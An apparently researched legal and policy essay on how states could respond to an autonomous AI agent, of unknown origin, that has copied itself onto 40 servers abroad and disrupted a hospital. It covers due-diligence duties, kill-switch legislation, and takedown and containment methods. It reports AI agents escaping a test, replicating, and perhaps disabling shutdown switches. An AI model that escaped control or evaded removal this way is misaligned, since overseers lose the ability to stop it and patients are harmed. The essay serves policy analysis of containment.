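| Czech Republic | Unlawful and harmful activity, especially by private individuals | Probably covered |
| Romania | Acts of a non-state actor or another state | Covered if somebody counts as the actor |
| Australia | An internationally wrongful act | Not covered on a literal reading |

The African Union also refers to internationally wrongful acts, but it says that non-state actors often commit them, so it can't be using the term in its strict sense.

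A host state might use Romania's wording to argue that an agent nobody directs is just a malfunctioning program and not an actor, a possibility none of these governments had in mind. This argument seems weak, because somebody launched the agent, and that person is a non-state actor even if they have since forgotten about it. The host would also have to prove that nobody is directing the agent, which is as hard for the host as for the victim.

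Several governments value the duty because victims often can't tell who is responsible. Norway and Japan say that a host state may have to answer for its own failure to meet the duty when nobody can attribute the operation to a state. The duty therefore suits an intrusion with no known sponsor better than almost any other rule between states does.

The hospital's government can also use another of the 2015 norms, 13(h), under which states should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity against another state's critical infrastructure. It is as voluntary as 13(c), but it doesn't depend on an internationally wrongful act, so it is the better norm to cite for a hospital.

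### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

In 2001 the International Law Commission also completed articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit, such as running a chemical plant near a border, so nobody has to show a wrongful act. The state where the activity happens must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. It should authorise the activity beforehand, have the risks assessed, and warn other states at once in an emergency.

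These articles suit the three host states poorly, because the owner of a captured server isn't carrying on a hazardous activity and the government had nothing to authorise. They better suit a state where a company tests agents that can break into other people's systems. If the agent that broke into the hospital turned out to have escaped from a laboratory, the hospital's government could ask whether the laboratory's home state had required anyone to assess that risk.

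Israel objects to borrowing from environmental law. It argues that a government usually controls or oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. The objection is good for thousands of captured servers but weaker for the companies that train the most capable models, because there are few of them and their governments know who they are.

The articles also cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They might cover injuries to patients after equipment failed, but not the theft of patients' records. Costa Rica would extend the duty to non-physical harm, including harm caused through computer networks. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) also counts non-physical harm, and treats "harm prevention" as a better name for the aim of due diligence. But the articles are not a treaty, and few governments have gone as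 far as Costa Rica. The articles give the hospital's government a reason to demand oversight and early warning from a laboratory's home state, but only a weak basis for telling a host state to disconnect a machine immediately.

### Knowledge, capacity and feasible measures

A host state is responsible for failing to stop the activity only if it knew about it. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court could infer that Albania knew about the mines because Albania kept a close watch on its coast. Governments don't watch the servers on their territory that closely, and Austria, New Zealand and Norway, among others, say that they have no duty to. The African Union points out that even in that case the Court refused to infer knowledge from territorial control alone. Kreuzer likewise rejects a presumption of knowledge that the host would have to rebut.

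Many governments also judge a state by what it should have known. Norway defines this as what the state would have learned in the normal course of events, and thinks the test is easier to meet when the attack uses well-known, easily detected malware. By that standard, the three host states could be excused for missing a new agent in its first week, but they would be much harder to excuse after a security company had published instructions for finding it. New Zealand would accept only actual knowledge. Ireland accepts the broader test but concedes that states have no shared understanding of it.

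The hospital's government can remove most of this uncertainty about whether a host state knows by sending it a specific warning. Japan and the United States refer to notification, and Austria gives an example close to the hospital case. In it, one state traces a ransomware attack on its foreign ministry to another state's territory but can't attribute the attack to that state. It notifies the other government, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers that refusal a breach.

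Once the host state knows, it has to do what is feasible. Estonia's examples include warning others, sharing data, investigating, prosecuting, and accepting outside help. Switzerland expects a host to close any loopholes immediately and help trace the incident. The Dutch government's example is closest to the hospital's needs. It says it could ask another country to shut down servers attacking the Netherlands even if no one had established that a state was responsible. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C*, an explanation of norm 13(c), adds that a host's efforts should be proportionate as well as effective. Cutting off a whole hosting company to stop four copies of the agent would be hard to justify if the company could isolate the four machines.

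Governments that accept the duty agree that it requires effort rather than success. Italy says that a state that has made its best efforts can't be liable if the attack continues. The effort expected also depends on a state's means. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew of it. Austria says that every state should at least maintain enough infrastructure and expertise to exercise some diligence.

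Most positions also require serious harm. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, while the Czech Republic mentions attacks on medical facilities. A disabled hospital network would meet either standard. A host state might still argue that the few copies on its territory did little damage by themselves. Kreuzer's view that cumulative harm counts is a good answer, because otherwise an agent could divide its work among so many states that none had a duty to act.

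### When each host state's duty begins and ends

Suppose that the agent's copies stay on a machine for an average of six hours, then install themselves elsewhere and delete the old copy. If departures are equally likely at any moment, the number of the original 40 copies still in place after *t* hours is about

40 × e^(−*t*/6).

A host state that acted within an hour would find the agent still on roughly 34 of the machines. After six hours it would find the agent on about 15, and after a day on perhaps one. If a request took three days to pass through two foreign ministries, the police would reach the machines long after the agent had left them.

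Those visits might still be useful. An abandoned machine may hold files, or a record of the next machine the agent contacted. If the agent leaves its old copies running when it spreads, late action also removes them. But a government that wants to catch moving copies needs a faster route than a diplomatic note. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) already contact one another directly, and the positions that mention notification don't require it to come from a diplomat. The hospital's government should have its CERT warn the host's CERT within the hour, and send the formal note afterwards as a record.

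The three host states might be in quite different positions. In this example, State A has a well-equipped response team, State B has a handful of technicians, and State C treats due diligence as voluntary.

| Host state | When the duty begins | What the host should do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the first credible warning, or earlier if it missed signs that it should have noticed | Isolate the named machines, search for further copies, and inform the hospital's government | No copy is operating from its territory, or it has done everything feasible |
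| B | On the warning, because it had little chance of detecting the agent itself | Order hosting companies to disconnect the machines, and accept help with the rest | It has used the means available to it, even if copies remain |
| C | On its own view never as law, though the voluntary norms apply once it knows | Take reasonable steps as a matter of good conduct | The same point as for A or B, depending on its means |

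If a copy of the agent moves from State A to State B, State A no longer has anything to stop. In Austria's view, State A must still at least inform the injured state, and in Switzerland's it should help with tracing. State B has a duty to remove the copy only once it learns of it or should have learned of it. Until then, no state has that duty, so a copy that moves every six hours could spend most of its existence without any state being obliged to remove it.

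State A could close the gap by warning State B directly as soon as its technicians saw where the copy had gone, but little obliges it to do so. Italy says states have no general duty to share information, even with the victim. The minimum duty Austria recognizes is to inform the injured state, not the next host. Kreuzer thinks a duty to notify is only beginning to emerge, and describes governments as reluctant to commit to one. The hospital's government should therefore ask each host for permission to share that host's findings with the others.

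A copy might also move to another machine within State A, or leave and return a week later. The hospital's government should not have to start again each time, because State A would already know that the agent was active on its territory and how to recognise it. Under the "should have known" test, State A ought to look for further copies for as long as the attack lasts. New Zealand's stricter test would require the hospital's government to report every new machine.

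### Chircop's proposal to attribute the attack to the host

Chircop (2018), in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace*, goes further and proposes making due diligence a standard of attribution. He argues that the difficulty of attribution prevents the rules of state responsibility from working in cyberspace, and that the Tallinn Manual offered no solution. Under his proposal, if a host state ignored a warning, the attack itself would count as that state's act, whereas on the usual view the state is responsible only for ignoring the warning.

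The proposal appeals to victims of an undirected agent because it gives them a responsible state where there would otherwise be none. It could also greatly increase the host state's responsibility. A host state that left four copies running would be responsible for the closure of a hospital network as well as for its own failure to act.

That result is hard to defend when several states are involved. If State A ignored its warning while the other two states cooperated, the proposal could make State A responsible for an attack that ran mostly from the other two's territory. A lawyer could limit State A's share to what its own machines did, but this would require separating the work of 40 copies that acted together.

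The proposal would also be circular if it relied on norm 13(c). The host would be responsible because it allowed an internationally wrongful act, but the intrusion would be such an act only because the host was responsible for it. A test based on serious harm to another state avoids this problem.

The strongest objection concerns poorer states. *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, argues that a uniform standard can't work because states aren't equal in cyberspace, and that developing countries may be unable to monitor their networks well enough to meet it. Falling short would have much worse consequences under Chircop's proposal than under the usual rule. State B might be treated as the attacker of a foreign hospital because its few technicians had missed the agent.

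A defender of the proposal could scale the standard to each state's capacity, as most governments already do with the ordinary duty. State B would then not be responsible for what it couldn't have seen. But the proposal would lose much of its value, because an agent that looks for badly defended machines will often find them in states like State B. The attack would then again be attributable to nobody.

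The ordinary duty seems the better choice. The host state's failure is already attributable to it, as Schmid and Erceiş argue, so the victim has a responsible state without treating the host as the attacker. However, the hospital's government may recover less, since it can hold a negligent host responsible only for the harm that prompt action would have prevented.

### What to put in a request

A request should enable a technician in the host state to act within minutes, and should later allow a lawyer to show what the host knew and when. It should contain:

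1. **The machines.** List each internet address with the exact time at which the agent used it and the name of the hosting company. Addresses in a cloud service can pass from one customer to another within hours, so an address without a time may lead to the wrong machine.
2. **The harm.** Describe what has stopped working at the hospital and whether patients are in danger. This shows that the consequences are serious and that the target is critical infrastructure.
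3. **The evidence.** Supply original log entries and samples of the agent's files, and keep them separate from the investigators' conclusions. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to false signals generated by machines, so the host needs material that it can check.
4. **The action requested.** Ask the host to isolate each machine from the network without switching it off or wiping it, and to preserve its memory, disk and connection records. A restart could destroy the agent's working memory.
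5. **Instructions for finding the next copy.** Include file fingerprints and typical behaviour, and ask the host to keep searching for a stated period, such as two weeks. The host will then know what to look for when a copy moves.
6. **What the request does not allege.** State that the sponsor is not yet identified and that the request doesn't accuse the host of the intrusion. Ask for an acknowledgement, and make clear that acknowledging the request admits nothing.
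7. **Help and contacts.** Offer technical assistance, name an official who is available day and night, and ask for permission to share the results with the other host states.

The legal paragraph should be short. For State A it can cite the duty of due diligence, but for State C it should rely on the voluntary norms and the host's own public statements. It should not describe the intrusion only as an internationally wrongful act, because the investigators have found no state behind it and the host could refuse on that ground.

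The victim state should also tell the host state that the machines probably belong to other victims. Police who mistake the registered owner for the attacker may waste a day investigating them, when the owner's cooperation is often the quickest lawful way to get access to the machine.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel they could use for urgent warnings of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal.

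The two governments announced their agreement after a summit in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe a communication channel for incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House called the incidents "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference is probably harmless, since Trump applies the term to AI in general, but an official looking for a reason not to answer could argue that a mediocre agent running open weights is not a superintelligence.

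The hospital case is close to what outside experts expect the channel to handle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely reason to send an alert. He says both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

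Governments need domestic reporting of intrusions because they can't warn each other about incidents they haven't heard of. In the Medicare case, which Australia has linked to an OpenAI agent, according to VOA, 84 days passed before the Australian government learned of the intrusion. A fast hotline between governments would have done little to shorten that delay.

The channel may also be poorly suited to cases like the hospital's, where investigators don't know where the agent came from. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That works when a company tells its government that an agent has escaped, but it doesn't obviously cover an agent of unknown origin. To be useful in such cases, the channel would also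 have to accept reports that an unidentified agent is running on machines in the other country.

Such a message would also have a legal effect, because it would put the receiving government on notice, and the American position is that a government on notice must take reasonable steps. This might make both governments cautious about what they accept through the channel. They could agree in advance that an alert is not an accusation, but they would be unwise to agree that it has no legal significance, since that would remove one reason to act on it.

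There is still little public information about how the channel works. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel and that the next summit would advance the wider dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed.

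No use of the channel appears to have become public by late November 2026. Even a working channel would directly help the hospital's government only if that government were one of the two parties or if some of the 40 machines were in the United States or China. A government outside the channel would still have to persuade one party to pass its warning to the other.

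## Stopping the agent, at home and abroad

While the hospital's government waits for the three host states to answer, it can also try to stop the agent. It should start with the mildest measures, because they do less harm to bystanders and because, if it later deletes files in another country without permission, it will have to show that nothing milder would have worked.

| Measure | Legal ground | Who can act | How it fails |
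|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel model access and cloud accounts | The provider's terms of service, or a government order | Model providers and cloud companies | The agent has other keys or runs its own weights |
| Remove copies at home | A court warrant | Police | Police miss some copies, and these spread again |
| Remove copies abroad with consent | The host state's permission | The host's police, with foreign help | Some states refuse or answer too late |
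| Remove copies abroad without consent | Countermeasures, self-defence or necessity | The victim state's cyber forces | None of the three grounds fits, or the removal damages something else |
| Shut down networks | Emergency powers at home, with no obvious ground abroad | Governments and network operators | Everyone else loses service, and copies with their own weights keep running |

### Cancelling access to models and clouds

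A model provider can cut off an agent without a court's permission, because its terms of service normally forbid hacking. The government only has to help the provider find the account. A cloud company can suspend a rented machine in the same way, once it has preserved the evidence.

If the agent holds a pool of stolen keys, as the ARTEX agents did, cancelling one leaves the rest working. Providers could collect all the keys they can find and cancel them at the same time, but the agent would keep running while several competing companies coordinated. That delay is hard to justify when patients are at risk. Each stolen key also has a legitimate owner, possibly another hospital, that will need a replacement.

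Most companies would presumably help voluntarily. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, would let the government compel the rest. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend individual accounts, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

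The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Serious incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

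An attack on a single hospital could qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, because the definition requires no minimum damage. But the secretary would have to decide what an unknown operator intended. If a criminal launched the agent to attack hospitals, the attack might not qualify, because the agent is doing what its operator wanted. A lawyer could reply that the words "developer or operator" make it enough for the agent to act against the developer's intentions. An order wouldn't stop the 40 copies if they ran an open-weight model, since the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

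The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but this one began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft is timestamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, which may explain the gap. OpenAI's critics could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

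Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the more basic problem that a capable model may copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The bill counts interference with a shutdown as an incident, but its remedy is another shutdown order. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator John Kennedy wants companies, not any government, to control the switch, and Bill Gates considers a switch "not enough" without continuous automated monitoring. The July intrusion supports Gates's view, because OpenAI stopped the test runs six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

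On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill fails, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when Lieu will chair the House Democrats' caucus and his party will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

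### PlugX, a worm whose controllers had let go

Copies that don't depend on a provider have to be removed from the machines they run on. Police in several countries have done this with a version of PlugX that nobody was controlling anymore. PlugX is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker operate someone else's computer, and hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. This version was also a worm, copying itself onto USB drives and from there to other computers. It spread around the world and kept running after its operators stopped using the server that controlled it.

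In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found that the server's internet address was no longer in use and took it over for $7. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) of Sekoia report that infected computers then began contacting the new server about a thousand times a second. Over six months their team counted more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day.

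The worm's encryption was weak enough for Sekoia to send it commands. Half of the key was in the worm's code, the server supplied the other half, and the worm never checked who ran the server. An abandoned worm is therefore dangerous even if its makers never return. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that anyone else who acquired the server's address could have taken over the same computers.

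Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove it:

- **The worm's own delete command.** A single reply from the server made PlugX erase itself from a computer, and the same reply worked on every computer. Infected USB drives stayed infected.
- **A cleaning program.** Six replies could install and run a small program that also cleaned any USB drive plugged in at the time. It had to move and delete files on people's drives, which the team considered very intrusive.

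Sekoia could have sent the delete command to infected computers worldwide but had legal concerns, so it offered national authorities what it called "sovereign disinfection", in which each state decided whether to clean the computers on its own territory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes a website, built in a week, where officials could log in, see the infections in their country, and choose which networks to clean. The campaign mainly used the simpler delete command.

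French authorities launched their operation on 18 July 2024, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Early results covered about a hundred organisations in France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta, according to SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*. By the end, 34 countries had asked for data on their infections and 22 had shown interest in removing them, but only ten had gone ahead. The server had sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because USB drives reinfected cleaned computers.

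The FBI obtained its first court order in August 2024. By the time its last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025). The FBI told owners only afterwards, through their internet providers. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that the FBI waited because advance notice might have let the hackers adjust the malware.

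The share of American infections that the FBI removed is hard to estimate. *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the control server, but a computer can use many addresses over time, and a whole office can share one.

A commenter on Schneier's post argued that only an emergency could justify altering private computers like this, and that malware several years old didn't qualify. Another replied that the milder alternative, disconnecting infected customers, would leave their computers infected, and the hackers could still reach them through the next network they joined. The second argument is stronger, especially for a worm, because an infected computer also endangers other people's computers. A hospital with its systems down would also meet the first commenter's requirement of an emergency.

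### Removing an AI agent at home

According to court documents cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, China's government paid a hacking group to develop this version of PlugX. But the removal didn't depend on knowing the sponsor, because police can get a search warrant without a suspect. The warrant requires evidence of a crime and a description of what police will search. Since 2016, American federal rules have also let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers across many districts. If some of the agent's copies were in the hospital's own country, police there could probably use similar powers, provided the law there allows them to alter a computer as well as search it.

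The technical side would be harder. An AI agent may have no delete command and no central address to take over, but some agents rely on a shared channel. OpenAI's agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face this way, so whoever controlled the dataset could presumably have sent the captured machines an instruction to stop. Investigators should look for such a channel before cleaning machines one at a time. They could also put an instruction to shut down where the agent will read it, but many models are trained to ignore such instructions from unknown sources.

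If none of this works, police or the machines' owners have to isolate each machine, preserve the evidence, delete the agent, and fix the weakness that let it in. An agent may notice that copies are disappearing and change how it hides, which PlugX couldn't do. Police who send a removal command should therefore test it on a captured copy first, then send it to as many machines as possible at once.

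The biggest difference between the worm and an agent is speed. The French operation began ten months after Sekoia took over the address, and the American one finished six months after that. That delay was tolerable for a worm that spread on USB drives, but an agent that copies itself over the internet could have moved to thousands of new machines by then.

### How much each sweep has to remove

Suppose that the agent's copies double every 12 hours and defenders remove what they can find once a day. The number of copies quadruples between sweeps, so each sweep must remove more than three-quarters of them for the total to fall. In general, if copies double every *D* hours and sweeps are *T* hours apart, the share that each sweep removes must exceed

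1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*).

| Time between sweeps | Share that each sweep must exceed, if copies double every 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 29% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 75% |
| 48 hours | 94% |
| 72 hours | 98% |

Sweeping twice as often helps more than searching somewhat more thoroughly. Starting from the 40 known copies, daily sweeps that remove 70 per cent of copies would leave about 143 after a week. Removing 80 per cent each day would bring the expected number below one in 17 days, and removing 90 per cent would do so in five.

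These figures assume that defenders are equally thorough everywhere. If one state refuses to act, the copies there survive every sweep and keep producing more. If one new copy in ten lands in that state, the number left after each sweep would grow by 30 per cent a day, even if every other state removed all of its copies daily. A high average removal rate won't stop the agent if it has one safe place to run, which is why a government might consider acting there without that state's permission.

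The 12-hour doubling time is only an illustration. Copies in Palisade's demonstration spread faster, but on machines the researchers had prepared. In a real intrusion, growth would slow as the agent ran out of machines able to run its model. Defenders can slow it sooner by fixing the vulnerability the agent exploits, since the agent can copy itself back onto a machine that has been cleaned but not fixed.

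### Removing copies abroad with consent

A state can let another state's police or a foreign company act on its territory, and an operation that stays within that permission doesn't violate its sovereignty. State B, with only a few technicians, might welcome the help. State B's own law must still allow the intrusion into private machines, so its police may need a local court order.

Governments already run joint operations of this kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes action in seven countries against a network of more than 700,000 infected computers. The Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) reports that authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania helped the United States disrupt another piece of malware that year.

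In the PlugX case, 34 countries showed interest in cooperating, but only ten acted. Those states had months to decide, whereas in the hospital case late approval may do little good. Governments could agree in advance on what a foreign team may do, such as isolating a machine or deleting files that match a shared fingerprint, and let an official on duty approve each operation within the hour. Sekoia's portal shows that the technical part is easy.

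A state's consent covers only its own territory. If a copy of the agent moves from State B to State C during the operation, the team has to stop and ask State C for consent.

### Acting abroad without consent

Governments disagree on whether deleting a program from a server in another state breaks international law. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he knew of no specific rule against interfering with another state's networks, unless the interference amounts to prohibited intervention in its affairs. On that view, the hospital's government might not need any excuse. France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland have taken the opposite position. Schmitt (2020) considers theirs more defensible in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*. He has argued that an operation violates sovereignty if it does enough damage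 on another state's territory or usurps its government's functions. Cleaning computers under police powers is one of those functions, so even a harmless deletion could be a violation.

**Countermeasures** are the usual excuse for such a violation, but they are allowed only against a state that has already committed a wrong, and an intrusion that no state directed does not count as one. A host state may still commit a wrong if it ignores a warning and so breaches its duty of due diligence. Schmitt accepts that the victim state could then direct a countermeasure at the intruder on the host state's territory. In the hospital case, this argument could work only against State C, which denies that the duty binds it. State A is cooperating and State B is doing what it can, so neither has done anything wrong.

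Before taking countermeasures even against State C, the hospital's government would have to call on it to meet its obligations. The government would normally also have to announce the countermeasures, although France, the Netherlands and the United States reject that requirement where notice might defeat the purpose. The harm to State C would have to be proportionate to the hospital's injury, and the government couldn't act to punish. The International Law Commission says a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if the government were mistaken about State C's obligations, it would itself have broken the law.

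**Self-defence** requires an armed attack. A cyber operation that causes significant injury or physical damage can be one, but states disagree about anything less. France has taken the broadest view, which includes failures of critical infrastructure that have significant consequences. An attack that killed patients might therefore qualify by its effects, but the government would still have to say who attacked it. States already dispute whether they can use self-defence against private groups on the territory of a state that isn't responsible for them, and an agent that nobody directs is a harder case. Self-defence mainly justifies force, and deleting a program rarely involves any, so a government that invoked it to delete files would be making a grave accusation for little legal benefit.

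The United States has adopted a permissive policy. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that sets up a programme for private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. The companies may target a group if intelligence agencies can't clearly connect it to a foreign government. Failure to find a state sponsor therefore makes action easier under the memorandum, although it makes countermeasures harder under international law. The memorandum covers only groups, and an undirected agent has no group behind it, though officials might assume that it does. An American authorisation also doesn't resolve a host state's objections.

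A government might want to use its own AI agents to hunt the intruder, because frequent sweeps are so important. Such agents carry the same risks as software that hacks back automatically. Just Security's article recommends testing them on simulated networks, monitoring them live, building in a way to stop them, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. If a hunting agent crossed from State C into a fourth country and disabled a server there, the hospital's government would owe that country an explanation and probably reparation, because a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to.

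### Testing necessity on the hospital case

Necessity is the most promising ground for acting without consent because, as Schmitt explains, a state can plead it without knowing who launched the operation, and even against a state that is not responsible for the danger. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles sets out the conditions, and Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual applies the plea to cyber operations. The hospital's government would have to meet every condition for each state where it wanted to act.

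The government has to identify an essential interest, and Schmitt stresses that calling the hospital critical infrastructure isn't enough. Keeping patients alive is clearly essential, but keeping the hospital's billing system running probably isn't.

**The peril must be grave.** Neither the articles nor later practice defines "grave" precisely. If the hospital has stopped emergency surgery and the nearest alternative is hours away, the peril is grave. If neighbouring hospitals can take all its patients, the government has a weaker case.

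**An imminent peril.** The harm has already begun, but the government must show that the copies abroad will cause more of it. If the hospital has disconnected itself and is restoring its systems from backups, deleting those copies may not prevent any further harm. Evidence that the copies keep breaking back in, or are entering a second hospital, would meet this condition. The International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that the mere possibility of a peril isn't enough.

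The hardest condition to meet is that the action must be **the only way** to protect the interest at stake. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the plea fails if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient. The hospital can block the 40 addresses, although the agent may return from others. The government can ask host states, hosting companies and the machines' owners to act. State A answers within the hour, so the plea fails there. State B accepts help, so the government can act with its consent. Only State C might leave the government without an alternative, and only after State C has refused or let an urgent deadline pass.

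The act must also be able to protect the patients. If the agent is spreading through a dozen other countries, removing it from State C may not help them. The government's case is strongest when State C is the last safe place for the agent, or when a copy there coordinates the attack on the hospital.

**No serious harm to others' essential interests.** The machines in State C belong to other victims, and one might control a clinic or a water plant. The government should identify what each machine does before interfering with it, prefer isolation to deletion, and use a reversible command. It again bears the risk of a mistake because, according to Schmitt, a state remains responsible if its response unexpectedly does serious harm to another state's essential interests.

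A government can't plead necessity if it helped to cause the danger. The commentary says the contribution must be substantial, so the hospital's old software probably wouldn't count, but an agent that had escaped from the government's own intelligence service would.

A state can't plead necessity to excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. Deleting a program is far from aggression, but physically destroying a data centre would be much harder to justify.

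The government could therefore make a respectable case for a brief operation on a few machines in State C, if it knew what those machines did and State C had refused to act. The closest physical precedent is from 1967, when the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the British coast, outside territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil after other methods had failed, and no state protested. The International Law Commission uses the case to illustrate necessity, although Britain offered no legal justification at the time. The comparison has limits, since bombing a wreck at sea is less likely to harm anyone than cleaning a server in another country.

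### Whether states should rely on necessity

In *The Plea of Necessity* (2021), Louise Arimatsu and Michael Schmitt defended the plea and argued that governments overlook it as a response to hostile cyber operations. States can invoke it when the attacker is unknown or isn't a state, which are the cases where they can't use countermeasures. Schmitt had already written that it "fills key gaps" left by the requirements for countermeasures. Its defenders can also point out that its strict conditions protect the host state, and that a government with dying patients will act anyway, so it is better to have a rule that governs what it does.

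Christian Schaller criticised the Tallinn Manual's treatment of necessity in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (2017), partly because the plea is open to abuse. The state that pleads necessity is the first to judge its own peril, using poorly defined terms, and the state that suffers the consequences may be innocent. Henning Lahmann, in *Unilateral Remedies to Cyber Operations* (2020), agrees that attribution problems often rule out self-defence and countermeasures, and accepts that necessity is available. But he finds the customary plea too flawed to rely on and proposes a special emergency regime for cyberspace.

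The defenders have the better argument about a single operation, because without the plea the hospital's government could not lawfully act in State C, however many patients were at risk. The critics are more persuasive about an agent that keeps spreading. Containing it could take weeks of daily sweeps in many countries, and a government that invoked an exception meant to be rare every day would in effect be running a foreign police operation. Other governments could cite the same precedent to enter that government's own networks. Lahmann's proposal would suit a spreading agent better, especially if it gave states advance permission for narrow removals and required them to report each one. Even if the plea succeeded, the hospital's government might still owe compensation for what it broke.

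### Shutting down networks

A government can also try to cut the agent's connections. At home it may have emergency powers to make internet providers block addresses or disconnect a region. Copies that rely on a commercial model over the internet would stop working, but copies with their own weights would keep running and could resume the attack when the connection returned. Shutting down another country's network without its consent would be far more intrusive than deleting a program there, and would very probably fail the necessity test because it would harm that country's essential services.

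Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, examines what governments could do about an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The options are ones that a state could in principle carry out alone and quickly:

- **High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. It could also disable power grids and hospitals, while some of the machines running the AI might survive.
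- **Global internet shutdown.** This would stop copies from communicating or spreading over the internet. It would also cut off payments, emergency services and the defenders themselves, and no single authority controls the whole internet.
- **Specialised "tool AI".** Defenders would release a narrower AI system to find or obstruct the rogue one. Such a system might fail against a more capable opponent or become a second problem.

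RAND found none of these measures reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), and concluded that each would be very hard to carry out and would involve great uncertainty and catastrophic collateral damage. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios. His paper is a preliminary study of a much worse emergency than the hospital's. All of these measures would do vastly more harm than an agent with 40 copies in three countries.

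RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that simulated a meeting of the US National Security Council's senior members after a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading, with no known motive. One of the main lessons was that governments would need proper attribution to shape their international response. The organisers could supply that attribution after a simulated week, but after a real intrusion, such as one on a hospital, a government may have to choose its measures without ever getting it.

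## Naming, sanctioning and compensating when there is no defendant

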